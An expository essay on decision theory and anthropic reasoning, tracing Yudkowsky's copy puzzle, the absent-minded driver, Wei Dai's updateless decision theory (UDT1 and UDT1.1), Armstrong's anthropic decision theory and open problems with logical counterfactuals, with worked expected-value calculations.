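Yudkowsky thought only 50% and 90% were defensible answers. The usual calculation gives 90%, because eighteen of the twenty copies see green on heads and only two do on tails. SSA and SIA agree on this if all twenty copies belong to the reference class, since the total number of copies is the same for heads and tails. The puzzle then doesn't depend on which of those two rules is right.

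The experimenter now makes an offer to every copy in a green room. If they all say yes, each copy in a green room receives $1 and each copy in a red room loses $3. You care equally about all the copies, and every dollar is worth the same to you. The green-room copies are in the same situation and think alike, so they will all give the same answer.

| Coin | Copies in green rooms | Copies in red rooms | Total if they accept |
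|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 18 gain $1 each | 2 lose $3 each | +$12 |
| Tails | 2 gain $1 each | 18 lose $3 each | −$52 |

Before the experiment, a policy of accepting is worth

0.5 × $12 − 0.5 × $52 = −$20

A copy who wakes up in a green room and updates to 90% gets a different answer:

0.9 × $12 − 0.1 × $52 = +$5.60

So you go to sleep hoping that your copies will refuse the offer, but every copy who gets it wants to accept. Yudkowsky concluded that an agent who foresaw this would change its decision rule to stop updating on such evidence.

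The conflict remains even if the agent is not altruistic and cares only about the number of paperclips in the world. Suppose that accepting creates one paperclip on heads and destroys three on tails. The plan to accept is worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −1 paperclip, but a copy who has updated expects to gain 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6. He had first suspected that altruism caused the conflict, perhaps by making the agent count the gains of its many green-room friends twice, once directly and once in the probability of being one of those friends.

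### Where the calculation goes wrong

Suppose the experimenter plays the original game a hundred times, and the coin lands heads in fifty of them. In total, 900 copies wake up in green rooms after heads and 100 after tails, so the coin landed heads for 90% of the copies in green rooms. If the copies always accept, they gain $600 in the heads games and lose $2,600 in the tails games, for a net loss of $2,000, or $20 a game.

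You get +$5.60 by averaging over the thousand green-room copies instead of the hundred games, which counts each gain of $12 eighteen times and each loss of $52 twice. The mistake is to multiply a proportion of copies by a sum of money that the copies win or lose together. There are several ways to avoid the mistake, and Yudkowsky's readers disagreed about which was right.

One response is to stop updating, as Yudkowsky's argument suggests, but he had noticed the problem with this the day before, in *Forcing Anthropics*. There he returned to the kind of case he had put to Dai in August, in which one result of a coin toss leads to far fewer copies of you waking up in red rooms than in green ones. If you wake up in a red room and ignore those numbers, you must consider both results equally likely.

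The same refusal causes trouble in cosmology. A Boltzmann brain is a brain that forms by chance out of random matter, with false memories. A large enough universe may contain some that have exactly your experiences. If you can't appeal to the relative numbers of observers, it is hard to say why you are probably not a Boltzmann brain. Yudkowsky found the case against updating "pretty damned compelling", but was very reluctant to accept this consequence. Dai answered that an AI running UDT would not conclude that it was a Boltzmann brain or that it wasn't, because it is always both. It could only note that most of the value it can create by deciding well lies near its instances that aren't Boltzmann brains. This is a good answer about what to do, but like Dai's earlier replies to Finney, it doesn't tell anyone what they should expect to see.

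Bostrom suggested to Yudkowsky that the copies could keep the 90% and divide the responsibility. A copy is one of eighteen deciders on heads and one of two on tails, so it should take credit for 1/18 of the result on heads and 1/2 on tails. In the paperclip game, accepting is then worth

0.9 × 1/18 × 1 − 0.1 × 1/2 × 3 = −0.1

and the copy refuses. The same correction makes accepting the original offer worth −$2. It is also how one reader reconciled the 91% in Dai's example of the ten-sided die with the payment to the subject's family.

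A small change to the game produces the same weights as Bostrom's suggestion without dividing responsibility, which does look like a trick. Yudkowsky's first reaction to the suggestion was "Ewwww". In the changed game, the experimenter picks one green-room copy at random to answer for all of them. A copy in a green room has a 1/18 chance of being picked if the coin landed heads and a 1/2 chance if it landed tails. Being picked is therefore evidence for tails, and it lowers the copy's probability of heads from 90% back to 50%. A copy who updates on everything it knows will then refuse. Since the copies always agree, the payoffs should be the same whether one of them answers or all of them do.

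Other readers thought that the error lay in how each copy reasons about the others. A copy who expects $5.60 is assuming that the rest will also accept, since otherwise nobody gets paid. If the copies update but follow CDT, each treats the others' answers as fixed. If you expect the others to accept, refusing would cancel a deal that you think is worth $5.60, so you accept. If you expect them to refuse, your answer changes nothing, so you may as well refuse too. Both outcomes are equilibria, as in Dai's television game of 2002, and the copies again need some way to settle on the better one. For agents who follow CDT, Yudkowsky suggested fining everyone $50 if the answers conflict, which gives the copies a reason to agree, although they could still agree on the wrong answer.

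### The same game without copies

A reader called Psy-Kosh soon asked, "Actually… how is this an anthropic situation AT ALL?" Psy-Kosh's version has twenty ordinary people, who can meet in advance to agree on a strategy. There are two buckets of twenty marbles, one with eighteen green and two red, the other with two green and eighteen red. A coin flip determines which bucket the group will use. Each person draws a marble, keeps it and sees only its colour. Everyone with a green marble then gets the offer from Yudkowsky's puzzle, with the same payments.

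The figures are still −$20 and +$5.60, but nobody is copied, and drawing a green marble is ordinary evidence about a bucket. Almost everyone would agree that someone who draws one should be 90% confident that most of the marbles were green. Yudkowsky called this "an extremely good point" and added a note to his post that Psy-Kosh had turned the puzzle into a non-anthropic problem.

Psy-Kosh concluded that if the original puzzle counted against anthropic updating, this one counted against Bayesian updating in general. But Psy-Kosh kept the 90%, saying in later replies that odd payment rules might change what a person with a green marble should do, but could not "magically change my epistemology."

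The economist Robin Hanson was unconvinced for a different reason. Game theory has many ordinary examples of people who make a plan and later want to depart from it, and Hanson thought Yudkowsky should try the known remedies for these before blaming anthropic updating. Dai replied that he blamed Bayesian updating in general, and that anthropic reasoning was just one application of UDT. He thought UDT seemed to remove all such inconsistencies from single-agent problems, but that games between several agents were still an open question.

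Hanson found it odd to claim a solution that left out the ordinary cases, all of which involve several agents. In one case he and Dai discussed, A can cheat B, and B can then punish A, though doing so also hurts B. B would like to commit to punishing A, but once A has cheated, punishment only makes B worse off. Under UDT, B doesn't treat the cheating as settled. If A can predict B, B's willingness to punish makes A less likely to cheat. However, A can reason in the same way and resolve to cheat whatever it predicts, expecting B to see that punishment is pointless. Dai admitted that UDT removes the inconsistency but allows more possible outcomes. The marble game has twenty players but avoids this problem because they all want the same thing.

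*Has anyone solved Psy-kosh's non-anthropic problem?*, a later LessWrong post, put the puzzle in a simpler form. Ten people who want to help children in Africa go into separate rooms, and someone tosses a coin. If it lands heads, one person is randomly chosen as a "decider"; if tails, nine are. Each person learns only whether they are a decider, and the deciders then say "yea" or "nay".

| Coin | Donation if all deciders say "yea" | Donation if all say "nay" |
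|---|---|---|
| Heads (1 decider) | $100 | $700 |
| Tails (9 deciders) | $1,000 | $700 |

If the deciders disagree, the charity gets nothing. A plan to say "yea" is worth $550, so the group should plan to say "nay". But a person who learns that they are a decider should be 90% confident of tails, and "yea" then seems to be worth 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $100 = $910. Readers of the post had to find which step was wrong, and replying that UDT requires "nay" did not count as an answer.

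I think the most helpful answer came from a reader who imagined an outsider making the choice after opening one of the ten doors at random and seeing whether the person behind it is a decider. If the person is a decider, the outsider should be 90% confident of tails and say "yea", which really is worth $910 on average. A policy of saying "yea" after finding a decider and "nay" otherwise averages $805, more than always saying "nay".

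The outsider and the decider have the same evidence, and each can reasonably believe that tails is 90% likely, but only the outsider can make good use of that probability. The outsider will find a decider in nine out of ten tails games and only one in ten heads games, so the outsider's answer tends to match the coin. The deciders' joint choice can't vary with the coin, because every game has at least one decider and every decider has learned the same thing. If they say "yea" on this evidence, they say it in every game.

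This is also why replacing 90% with 50% is not a general solution. *Outlawing Anthropics: Dissolving the Dilemma*, another later post, argued that a copy in a green room should stay at 50%. A reader replied with a bet that each green-room copy accepts or declines separately, winning $1 on heads or losing $3 on tails. A copy who uses 50% and considers only its own bet will decline, because the expected value is 0.5 × $1 − 0.5 × $3 = −$1. But the plan to accept has an expected value of 0.5 × $18 − 0.5 × $6 = $6, since eighteen copies win on heads and only two lose on tails. A copy who uses 90% will correctly accept this bet.

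The post's author responded that a copy who cares about all the others can keep the 50% probability and still accept, by adding up everyone's winnings. The reader thought this was a convoluted way of acting as if the probability were 90%. Their calculations agree and lead to the same choices. As with Sleeping Beauty's tickets, either probability can lead to the right bet if you count the payments correctly.

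### The absent-minded driver

Economists had been arguing about a similar conflict since 1997, when Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein published the problem of the absent-minded driver. A driver sets out on a road with two intersections, X and then Y. He gets 0 if he exits at X, 4 if he exits at Y, and 1 if he continues past both. The intersections look the same to him, and he can't remember whether he has already passed one.

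He would like to continue at X and exit at Y, but he can't tell them apart, so he must follow the same policy at both. If he always exits he gets 0, and if he always continues he gets 1. He can do better by leaving it to chance. Let *p* be the probability that he continues at any intersection. He then exits at Y with probability *p*(1 − *p*) and continues past both with probability *p*², so the planning-stage value is

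4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*²

The slope of this curve is 4 − 6*p*, which is zero when *p* = 2/3. The best policy is therefore to continue with probability 2/3, which gives an expected payoff of 8/3 − 4/3 = 4/3.

Now suppose the driver comes to an intersection and thinks again. He has been following his plan, so he reaches X on every trip and Y on two trips out of three. Three in every five of the intersections he comes to are therefore X, and he gives a probability of 3/5 to being there. He then considers changing his chance of continuing to *q*, and assumes that *q* will apply at both intersections. If he is at X, the rest of the trip is worth 4*q* − 3*q*². If he is at Y, it is worth 4(1 − *q*) + *q*, or 4 − 3*q*. His expected payoff seems to be

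3/5 × (4*q* − 3*q*²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3*q*) = 1.6 + 1.2*q* − 1.8*q*²

This is highest when *q* is 1/3. By this calculation, keeping to the plan is worth 1.6 and switching to 1/3 is worth 1.8. He has learned nothing unexpected on the road, yet he now wants to exit twice as often as he planned.

He would be wrong to switch. A driver who reasons like this does so on every trip, and a policy of continuing one time in three is worth only 1. Switching also raises his probability of being at X from 3/5 to 3/4, since three quarters of the intersections he meets are then X, and the same calculation then gives a 1/2 chance of continuing. If he keeps revising his probability and his policy together, he ends up continuing with probability 4/9, which is worth about 1.19.

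His calculation goes wrong because it counts the effect of his choice at Y twice, once when he imagines being at X and looking ahead, and again when he imagines already being at Y. Exiting is the right choice at Y, so the double counting makes exiting look better than it is.

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, replied that the considerations at the two stages differ but that there is no paradox. In their analysis, the driver controls only what he does at his current intersection and takes his behaviour at the other one as given.

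Suppose he expects to continue with probability 2/3 at the other intersection. If he is at X and continues, he will reach Y, where his expected payoff is 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2. If he is at Y, his payoff is 4 − 3*q* as before. Altogether he expects

3/5 × 2*q* + 2/5 × (4 − 3*q*) = 1.2*q* + 1.6 − 1.2*q* = 1.6

The terms in *q* cancel, so he expects 1.6 whatever he does at this intersection and has no reason to depart from the plan. He would have a reason to depart from any other policy. If he planned to continue less than two thirds of the time, he would now want to continue for certain, and if he planned to continue more often than that, he would want to exit.

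So a driver can update on being at an intersection, use a probability of being at X, and still have no reason to abandon the best plan, but he has no reason to prefer it either. Continuing for certain is also worth 1.6 by this calculation, though doing so at both intersections would get him only 1. He still has to get the figure of 2/3 from his plan. Arbital's *Absent-minded driver* remarks that this plan is complicated to reach using CDT, and that some formulations of CDT never recommend it.

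### What Dai made of the driver

Dai (2009) introduced the problem to LessWrong on 16 September in a post also called *The Absent-Minded Driver*. He asked why professional decision theorists, including a Nobel laureate, had not proposed the simplest solution, which is for the driver to remember the best plan, or work it out again at each intersection, and then carry it out. Dai wrote that UDT amounts to the same thing in problems of this kind.

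The test used by Aumann and colleagues is harder to apply, and Dai pointed out two other disadvantages. One is that several policies can pass the test when only one is best. Suppose that exiting at X is worth 1, exiting at Y is worth 0 and continuing past both is worth 2. Always continuing passes the test and is worth 2. Always exiting is worth only 1, but it also passes, because a driver who expects to exit at Y has no reason to go there. Dai had run into the same problem with equilibria in 2002.

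With the original payoffs, no policy passes if the driver can't randomize. If he plans always to continue, he is equally likely to be at X or Y, and exiting now would give him 2 on average instead of 1. If he plans always to exit, he can only be at X, and continuing now would get him 4. Always continuing is still clearly the better plan.

Dai offered several guesses about why the economists had not told the driver to follow his plan. Perhaps this was too obvious to publish, or it seemed wrong to ignore the probability of being at X. They may have wanted advice that humans could follow, and they weren't thinking of an AI that could rewrite its own decision rule. Robert Aumann's background in game theory may have made an equilibrium seem natural. They were also dealing with one puzzle, while LessWrong's contributors hoped to solve a whole collection at once.

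This is a little unfair to the economists, who did endorse the plan. In *The Forgetful Passenger*, Aumann, Hart and Perry repeated that the best decision at the planning stage is also the best one on the road. They assumed that the driver plans before he leaves, so if several policies pass their test, he can choose the best of them then. They disagree with Dai mainly about whether the driver needs a further justification once he is at an intersection. Such a justification isn't always available. In *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver*, Board changed the assumptions about which intersections the driver can tell apart, and constructed variants in which the best plan fails the test.

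Dai also solved the problem with his August 2009 algorithm. The world program runs S at X and, if S continues, again at Y. Each time, it gives S a random string as input so that S can randomize. S finds that exiting on a third of the possible strings gives the highest average payoff, so it follows that policy. It never calculates the probability of being at X.

A reader called pengvado tried to repair the driver's reasoning by letting the probability of being at X depend on the policy. If the driver continues with probability *p*, he visits Y *p* times for every visit to X, so the probability of being at X is 1/(1 + *p*). His expected payoff at an intersection is then

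(8*p* − 6*p*²)/(1 + *p*)

which is highest when *p* is about 0.53. As pengvado explained, this is the right formula for separate bets at each intersection, but the driver shouldn't maximize it. A trip that passes through both intersections counts twice in the average and pays only once. This is the same mistake as counting the $12 eighteen times in Yudkowsky's puzzle. Another reader proposed measuring the probability as a halfer would, which gives 1 − *p*/2, but this leads to about 0.58 and is also wrong.

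Dai answered that it was fairly easy to find the errors in such calculations, but hard to find a general algorithm that made the right decisions and, if possible, also made sense as an account of belief. UDT made the right decisions, but Dai admitted that it was not very satisfying as an account of belief because it made no use of the probability of being at X. A later commenter thought that no such probability exists, because on some trips the driver is at both intersections, so "I am at X and not at Y" is not simply true or false of a trip. That would explain why UDT can do without it. But Aumann and colleagues use this probability in their analysis and still agree with the plan, so the conflict doesn't show that the probability is meaningless.

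In November 2009 Dai returned to the absent-minded driver in a post on the reasons for and against Bayesian updating. According to *Timeline of Wei Dai publications*, the post discusses axioms by the economist Paolo Ghirardato. An agent's choices over time satisfy these axioms exactly when the agent maximizes expected utility and updates by Bayes' rule. Dai observed that both counterfactual mugging and the absent-minded driver violate one of the axioms, which he took as a reason to look for an alternative to updating.

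But counterfactual mugging counts more strongly against updating than the September puzzles do. In counterfactual mugging, the agent pays for the sake of a result it knows did not happen. Neither of the September puzzles requires this. A person with a green marble still thinks tails is possible, and a driver at an intersection has ruled out nothing that matters to his plan. Even with no predictor involved, both can go wrong if they update and then count a shared payoff too many times, but they can correct the counting and keep the updated probabilities. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, a much later LessWrong post, accordingly denies that a conflict with the best advance plan is enough to refute anthropic updating.

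## From single answers to whole policies: the later formal versions

When Dai solved the absent-minded driver, he described S as choosing a rule that covers every random string it might receive. But the algorithm he had published in August 2009 chooses an output only for the string S has received. Dai had assumed that this would still lead to the best overall rule, since S takes its other instances into account. In February 2010 he reported on LessWrong that the assumption was wrong, and gave a copying puzzle as the counterexample.

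### Two copies with different numbers

Omega tells you that it has just copied you and has given each copy a different number, 1 or 2. Your number is 1. You have to choose option A or option B without talking to the other copy. If you choose different options, each of you gets $10. If you choose the same one, neither of you gets anything.

S receives the input "1" and considers returning A. To evaluate this, it needs to know what returning A implies about its output on the input "2". Dai considered two possibilities:

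- Returning A on "1" implies that S returns A on "2". By symmetry, returning B on "1" implies B on "2". The copies then match whatever S does, and they get nothing.
- Returning A on "1" implies that S returns B on "2". By symmetry, returning B on "1" implies A on "2". Both options now seem to win $10, so S has no reason to prefer either and might as well return A. But the other copy reasons in the same way about its own input and also returns A, so they get nothing.

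In the vaccine game, the copies had no numbers and received the same input, so one output determined what both did. Here an output on "1" determines only what copy 1 does. Some LessWrong contributors made the difference precise with a version of UDT that searches for proofs. Given the input "1", it looks for a theorem of the form "if every instance that receives '1' returns A, the payoff is X". It can't easily find one, because the payoff also depends on the instance that receives "2". But it is easy to prove that each copy gets $10 if S returns A on "1" and B on "2".

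One reader said he would match 1 with A and 2 with B, and hope that his copy thought of the same thing. Dai agreed that people can solve the game, but wanted to know whether an algorithm could do so just by considering the logical connections between its instances.

A harder objection to answer is that the original August algorithm can win this game. It doesn't specify its mathematical intuition, so a programmer could supply one that assigns certainty to S returning A on "1" and B on "2". Copy 1 then expects $10 from A and nothing from B, copy 2 expects the reverse, and both choose correctly. However, nothing in the algorithm accounts for these beliefs, and a programmer who supplies them has in effect already chosen the policy.

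With other beliefs, the algorithm can get stuck on a poor result. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) imagine an experimenter who asks an agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, tells it this is the second round and asks again. Two green presses pay $10, two red presses pay $5, and one of each pays nothing. Suppose the agent thinks its other instance presses red with probability *r*, whatever it does itself. Pressing red is then worth 5*r* and pressing green is worth 10(1 − *r*), so red is better if *r* is above 2/3. An agent that expects red will press red in both rounds, and its expectation will be correct. Dai's television game of 2002 had a similar second-best equilibrium. If the experimenter didn't say which round it was, both instances would receive the same input, and the August algorithm would press green every time.

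### Choosing the whole map

Dai called the corrected algorithm UDT1.1, and the August version became known as UDT1 or UDT1.0. When UDT1.1 receives an input, it initially ignores the input and works out the consequences of every possible map from inputs to outputs. It selects the map with the best consequences, then returns the output that this map assigns to the input.

McAllister, in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, a short note from 2011, sets out both versions in mathematical notation. The corrected version uses these symbols:

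- *f* is an input-output map, or policy, which assigns one output to each input X.
- E is a sequence of execution histories, with one complete history for each world program P1, P2 and so on.
- U(E) is the utility of those histories taken together.
- M(*f*, E) is the probability that the world programs would have exactly these histories if the algorithm implemented *f*. McAllister, like Dai, calls M the mathematical intuition. For any given *f*, the probabilities add up to one.

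The expected utility of a map is then

EU(*f*) = Σ M(*f*, E) × U(E), summed over all E

UDT1.1 finds the map *f*\* with the highest expected utility and, on receiving X, returns *f*\*(X). In UDT1, M depends on the input and a single output instead of a map, and the algorithm does a separate calculation for each input. The UDT1.1 calculation is the same for every input, so an algorithm that stores *f*\* only needs to do it once.

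The numbered-copies game has one world program, which runs S on "1" and on "2", compares the outputs and pays the copies. Suppose U is the total they win. Both copies run S, so M gives probability 1 to the history in which copy 1 returns *f*(1) and copy 2 returns *f*(2).

| Map | Output on "1" | Output on "2" | EU(*f*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *f*1 | A | A | $0 |
| *f*2 | B | B | $0 |
| *f*3 | A | B | $20 |
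| *f*4 | B | A | $20 |

The last two maps are equally good. If S goes through the list in a fixed order and keeps the first of the best maps, both copies select *f*3. Copy 1 returns A, copy 2 returns B, and they win. The fixed order is essential because if each copy tossed its own coin to choose between *f*3 and *f*4, they would select different maps half the time and would then return the same letter.

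Dai claimed only that this works for agents with the same source code and the same preferences. One reader asked what would happen if Omega labelled two agents with a spade and a club instead of numbers. If their programs are different, they may represent these symbols differently, and so have no common order for listing the maps. Logical connections aren't always enough for a good result even when all the instances want the same thing, so Dai concluded that they may not be enough to produce a fair compromise between agents with different goals.

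Dai thus had to change the theory because of a copying puzzle, but the puzzle involves no self-locating uncertainty. Omega has told each copy which one it is, and there is only one possible world, so SSA and SIA assign the same probabilities. Like the vaccine game, the puzzle supports choosing for all one's instances together, but it doesn't support refusing to update.

### Anthropic decision theory

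UDT1.1 leaves the utility function open, so it doesn't specify how much copies should care about one another. In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Armstrong (2017; first version 2011) examines how the degree to which copies care about one another affects their choices. Anthropic probabilities alone don't determine a decision, because an agent also needs a view about whether its choice is evidence of what its copies will do. Armstrong therefore uses only what halfers and thirders both accept: the probabilities an outsider would give each world, the agent's values, and the fact that identical copies decide alike.

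The theory for identical copies has three principles:

- **Consistency over time.** An agent can commit itself to a later decision, unless its later self has forgotten the commitment or has different preferences.
- **Irrelevant outside details.** It makes no difference how a problem came about if the agents, choices, consequences and probabilities are the same.
- **Irrelevant inside details.** Two problems call for the same decision if the copies can make the same combinations of choices in both, and each combination has the same utility for each copy.

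Armstrong applies them to a variant of Sleeping Beauty called the incubator. A machine creates one Beauty if a coin lands heads, and two in identical rooms if it lands tails. Each Beauty can pay £*x* for a coupon worth £1 on tails. Nobody existed before the toss to make a plan, so it is unclear whose planning-stage value should count. Under the second principle, it shouldn't matter whether the machine made the Beauties from nothing or copied them from an earlier Beauty, who would have committed all her copies to the plan she considered best.

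Which plan is best depends on her values. If she wants the greatest total welfare, each copy should pay up to £2/3, for the same reason that Beauty pays this price when all her tickets count. If she wants the highest average welfare among the copies, each should pay up to £1/2. She may also include *N* other people in the average, none of whom the coupon affects. Buying then lowers the average by *x*/(*N* + 1) on heads and raises it by 2(1 − *x*)/(*N* + 2) on tails, so she should be indifferent when

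*x* = (2*N* + 2)/(3*N* + 4)

This is 1/2 if nobody else exists, about 0.65 if there are ten others, and close to 2/3 if there are very many. Probabilities under SSA shift in a similar way as the reference class grows. Armstrong points out that choosing a reference class closely resembles choosing whose welfare to average. The resemblance makes the choice easier to understand but no less arbitrary.

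Selfish copies want different things, so they need the third principle, and the price they will pay depends on what selfishness means. Suppose the two possible women are Beauty and Snow White, and that on heads the machine is equally likely to create either. If Beauty cares only about her own body, she is indifferent to what happens when Snow White exists alone. Buying is worth −*x*/4 + (1 − *x*)/2 to her, half its value to someone who wants the greatest total, so she pays the same price, £2/3. If she cares about whichever woman exists on heads, but only about herself on tails, buying is worth −*x*/2 + (1 − *x*)/2, and she pays £1/2.

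### Linked decisions

Armstrong extends the theory to non-identical agents by defining a linking, a restriction on the combinations of decisions two agents can reach. A linking is self-confirming if it comes true whenever both agents believe it. For example, two identical copies who believe they will decide alike will do so. If they believe they will decide differently, they both act on that belief in the same way, which makes it false. An agent that follows anthropic decision theory accepts a self-confirming linking with any other agent who would do the same. It then maximizes expected utility given that linking, using the outsider's probabilities for the worlds.

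The definition also explains what went wrong in Dai's game. "We will choose different letters" is not self-confirming, because two copies who believe it may both return A. "Copy 1 will return A and copy 2 will return B" is self-confirming, and believing it amounts to choosing the map *f*3.

But the same problem may have several self-confirming linkings. CDT corresponds to one of them, in which each agent believes that the other will choose independently. Other linkings are often better for both agents, but the agents may disagree about which is best and then have to negotiate. Armstrong assumes that they have an agreed way of dividing the gains, and so does not present the extended theory as a complete account of how agents ought to choose. The theory has the same gap as Dai's theory of agents with different goals.

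Armstrong describes anthropic decision theory as "nothing but the Anthropic version" of UDT and of functional decision theory, a later relative of UDT. Anthropic decision theory takes UDT's approach to copies and applies it to particular values, but it justifies that approach by principles about commitment and similar cases, without needing source code or world programs.

Armstrong also uses the theory to explain the Doomsday Argument as an effect of someone's values. Suppose an event X would ensure humanity's survival, and an unrelated event Y is equally likely. Someone can have a coupon that pays £1 if X happens or one that pays £1 if Y happens. If this person cares about average welfare, a pound is worth more in a world with fewer people. Let *p* be the probability of each event, and suppose that Ω people will ever live if X happens and ω if it doesn't. The coupons are then worth

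X coupon: *p*/Ω

Y coupon: *p* × (*p*/Ω + (1 − *p*)/ω)

With *p* at one half, 200 trillion people in the long future and 200 billion in the short one, the Y coupon is worth about 500 times as much. The person gives survival a probability of one half but prefers to win money when fewer people share the average. Someone who saw only this choice might wrongly conclude that the person expected humanity to die out soon. Because the preference explains the choice, the argument no longer supports pessimism as far as betting is concerned. This doesn't refute someone who thinks that SSA is the right rule for belief.

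### The cost of a complete plan

UDT1.1 solves the coordination problem by comparing every policy, which is usually impossible in practice. *UDT1.01*, the first in a series of posts that began in March 2024, calculates how the number of policies grows. Suppose an agent sees one of |O| possible observations at each of *n* steps and can respond with one of |A| actions. It might see about |O|ⁿ different histories, and a policy has to assign an action to each. The number of policies is therefore about

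|A| to the power of |O|ⁿ

With two observations, two actions and ten steps, there are 2 to the power of 1,024 policies, a number with more than 300 digits. The agent has to evaluate each policy separately unless it knows something about its environment, because an environment could always reward one policy and punish all the rest. *UDT1.01* identifies this as the point where earlier research on UDT stalled.

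The post also questions how updateless such an agent is. To compare policies at the start, it must already know how the world would respond to each one. In a toy problem, its author supplies this information, but a real agent would have to learn most of it. The post therefore proposes considering only environments with enough structure for an agent to learn about them, and looking for an algorithm that gradually improves its policy until no small change helps. This gives up the guarantee of coordination that had led Dai to UDT1.1, in return for an algorithm that a computer might be able to run.

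Demski and colleagues also have doubts about choosing a whole policy at once, although it makes their first theorem very easy to prove. They ask when an agent would have no reason to rewrite its own decision procedure. They assume that self-modification affects the results only through the behaviour it leads to. For any policy that includes self-modification, some policy without it produces the same behaviour and is therefore just as good, so UDT1.1 never strictly prefers to modify itself.

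They consider this result unsatisfying because a single calculation chooses all the actions, so the agent never has to trust its later self to work anything out. A powerful agent will face situations that it could not have thought through in advance. UDT1.0 is more realistic because it decides each case as it arises, but the corresponding theorem needs a much stronger assumption. It assumes that whenever a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, the agent also judges each of that policy's actions to be at least as good. This excludes the kind of problem that Dai had discovered, including the case of the red and green buttons, where the agent would do best to press green twice but expects to lose by pressing green now.

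A commenter on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* worries instead that a policy chosen at the start can lock in bad starting probabilities. An agent that initially gives almost no probability to the world it is actually in may never adopt a policy that works well there, whatever it observes.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes a learning agent that combines policy selection with updating. The agent has a list of candidate policies and a set of hypotheses about its environment. It calculates each policy's expected reward under the hypothesis least favourable to that policy, selects the policy with the highest result, and draws an action from it. The environment may depend on the policy, so the agent can represent Newcomb's problem. Unlike UDT1.1, the agent revises its beliefs after each observation and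 then compares the policies again.

### What depends on an output

The formula for UDT1.1 still reflects the puzzles about copies. U takes complete histories, as the vaccine game required. No term represents the probability of being copy 1, and nothing in U gives special weight to "me", which makes selfish values hard to express. Everything else an agent needs to know goes into M, but the formula includes no method for calculating M. McAllister notes that Dai did not even specify how much access M has to the source code of the world programs.

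*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) names two recent insights for future research to develop. One is policy selection, which UDT1.1 expresses. The other is logical counterfactuals, statements about what would follow if an algorithm returned something other than its actual output. These are difficult because a program's output is a mathematical fact. If S returns A on "1", then "S returns B on '1'" is as false as "2 + 2 = 5", and it is unclear what else would be true if S did return B.

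Drescher described how an agent could go wrong here. Suppose the agent knows that it always chooses the option with the highest utility, and it has found one worth 7. It then considers another option, which is actually worth 6. It reasons that if it chose this option, the option would have to be worth at least 7, because it always chooses the best. Each step seems valid, but the conclusion is useless for deciding what to do.

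One reader answered that S would instead take the world program, replace S with an instruction to return the option in question, and see what happened. This works if the world program explicitly runs S. It doesn't show what a predictor would do if it had proved something about S without running it, or what would happen to a clone whose program is slightly different. Another participant objected that whoever writes the world program has to decide in advance which events depend on S, which is what the theory was supposed to work out. A defender of the theory replied that the world program only describes the problem, and that the description would be just as hard to get right in English.

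An agent can also lose by calculating too much. Suppose the agent in Newcomb's problem has far more computing power than the predictor. It can simulate the predictor and learn the prediction, which now looks like a settled fact, so the agent takes both boxes. The predictor can't simulate the agent, but it can work out that the agent will reason this way, so it leaves the closed box empty. UDT1.1 ignores its observations when it chooses a policy, but not what it has proved. To win, it would also have to be updateless about mathematics. Dai still considered this problem open more than a decade after it appeared on LessWrong.

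Demski and colleagues use ordinary conditional probability instead of a separate theory of logical effects. Their agent treats its own policy as unknown and calculates the utility it expects given that it follows a particular policy. This is closer to EDT, and it gives M a definite meaning. But the agent's starting probabilities must then contain the right connections between its policy and everything else, so the difficulty is now in choosing those probabilities.

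*Operationalizing FDT* instead tries to define which mathematical facts depend on which. Its main example is Parfit's hitchhiker. A driver finds you stranded in the desert and will take you to town only if he predicts that you will pay him when you get there. Once you are in town, you have already observed a consequence of your algorithm paying. This can't happen with ordinary causes, because the effects of an action come after it. To evaluate paying and refusing properly, you have to disregard everything that depends on your choice, including the fact that you are in town.

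The post suggests finding these dependencies with the statistical tests used for ordinary causal graphs, which check whether two facts remain related once a third is known. The agent would need probabilities for mathematical statements from before it knew whether they were true. One proposal is to take them from an earlier stage of an algorithm that gradually learns such statements. Another proposal treats two facts as related if a proof of one makes the other easier to prove. The resulting procedure still relies on intuition at one step, and an agent following it doesn't pay in a version of counterfactual mugging that uses a mathematical fact as the coin.

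It also runs into the old problem with Sleeping Beauty. An agent that uses SIA considers tails twice as likely as heads. If it also credits its choice with the winnings from both tails awakenings, it doubles the value of tails again and accepts odds of four to one, when the best plan allows only two to one. *Operationalizing FDT* avoids this by giving up the anthropic update, but describes having to do so as unfortunate.

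In a 2023 post, *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai listed the definition of logical counterfactuals among the unsolved problems. He added that UDT assumes an agent has its own source code and inputs as strings of symbols, so its connections with other agents are at least well-defined mathematical questions. Humans have no such description of themselves, and Dai did not know how they should reason about whether someone else's decision is linked to their own.

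## Can an agent that updates reach the same plan?

UDT1.1 chooses a policy without using its observations. The puzzles about copies and awakenings are a reason to do this only if an agent that updates would do worse. To test this, suppose that each time Sleeping Beauty wakes, she may buy a ticket that costs *c* and pays 1 if the coin landed tails, and every ticket counts. The best plan, judged on Sunday, is to buy whenever *c* is below 2/3.

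### Four ways to price a ticket

To price the ticket after waking, Beauty needs a probability for heads, which is 1/2 if she is a halfer and 1/3 if she is a thirder. She also needs a way to treat her choice on the other day. If she follows CDT, she treats that choice as fixed and considers only the ticket in front of her. If she follows EDT, she takes buying now as evidence that she also buys on the other day, because her situation is exactly the same then. She therefore counts two tickets on tails.

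| Theory | Probability of heads | Expected gain from buying | Highest price |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | 1/3 | 2/3 × (1 − *c*) − 1/3 × *c* = 2/3 − *c* | 2/3 |
| CDT | 1/2 | 1/2 × (1 − *c*) − 1/2 × *c* = 1/2 − *c* | 1/2 |
| EDT | 1/2 | 1/2 × 2(1 − *c*) − 1/2 × *c* = 1 − 3*c*/2 | 2/3 |
| EDT | 1/3 | 2/3 × 2(1 − *c*) − 1/3 × *c* = 4/3 − 5*c*/3 | 4/5 |

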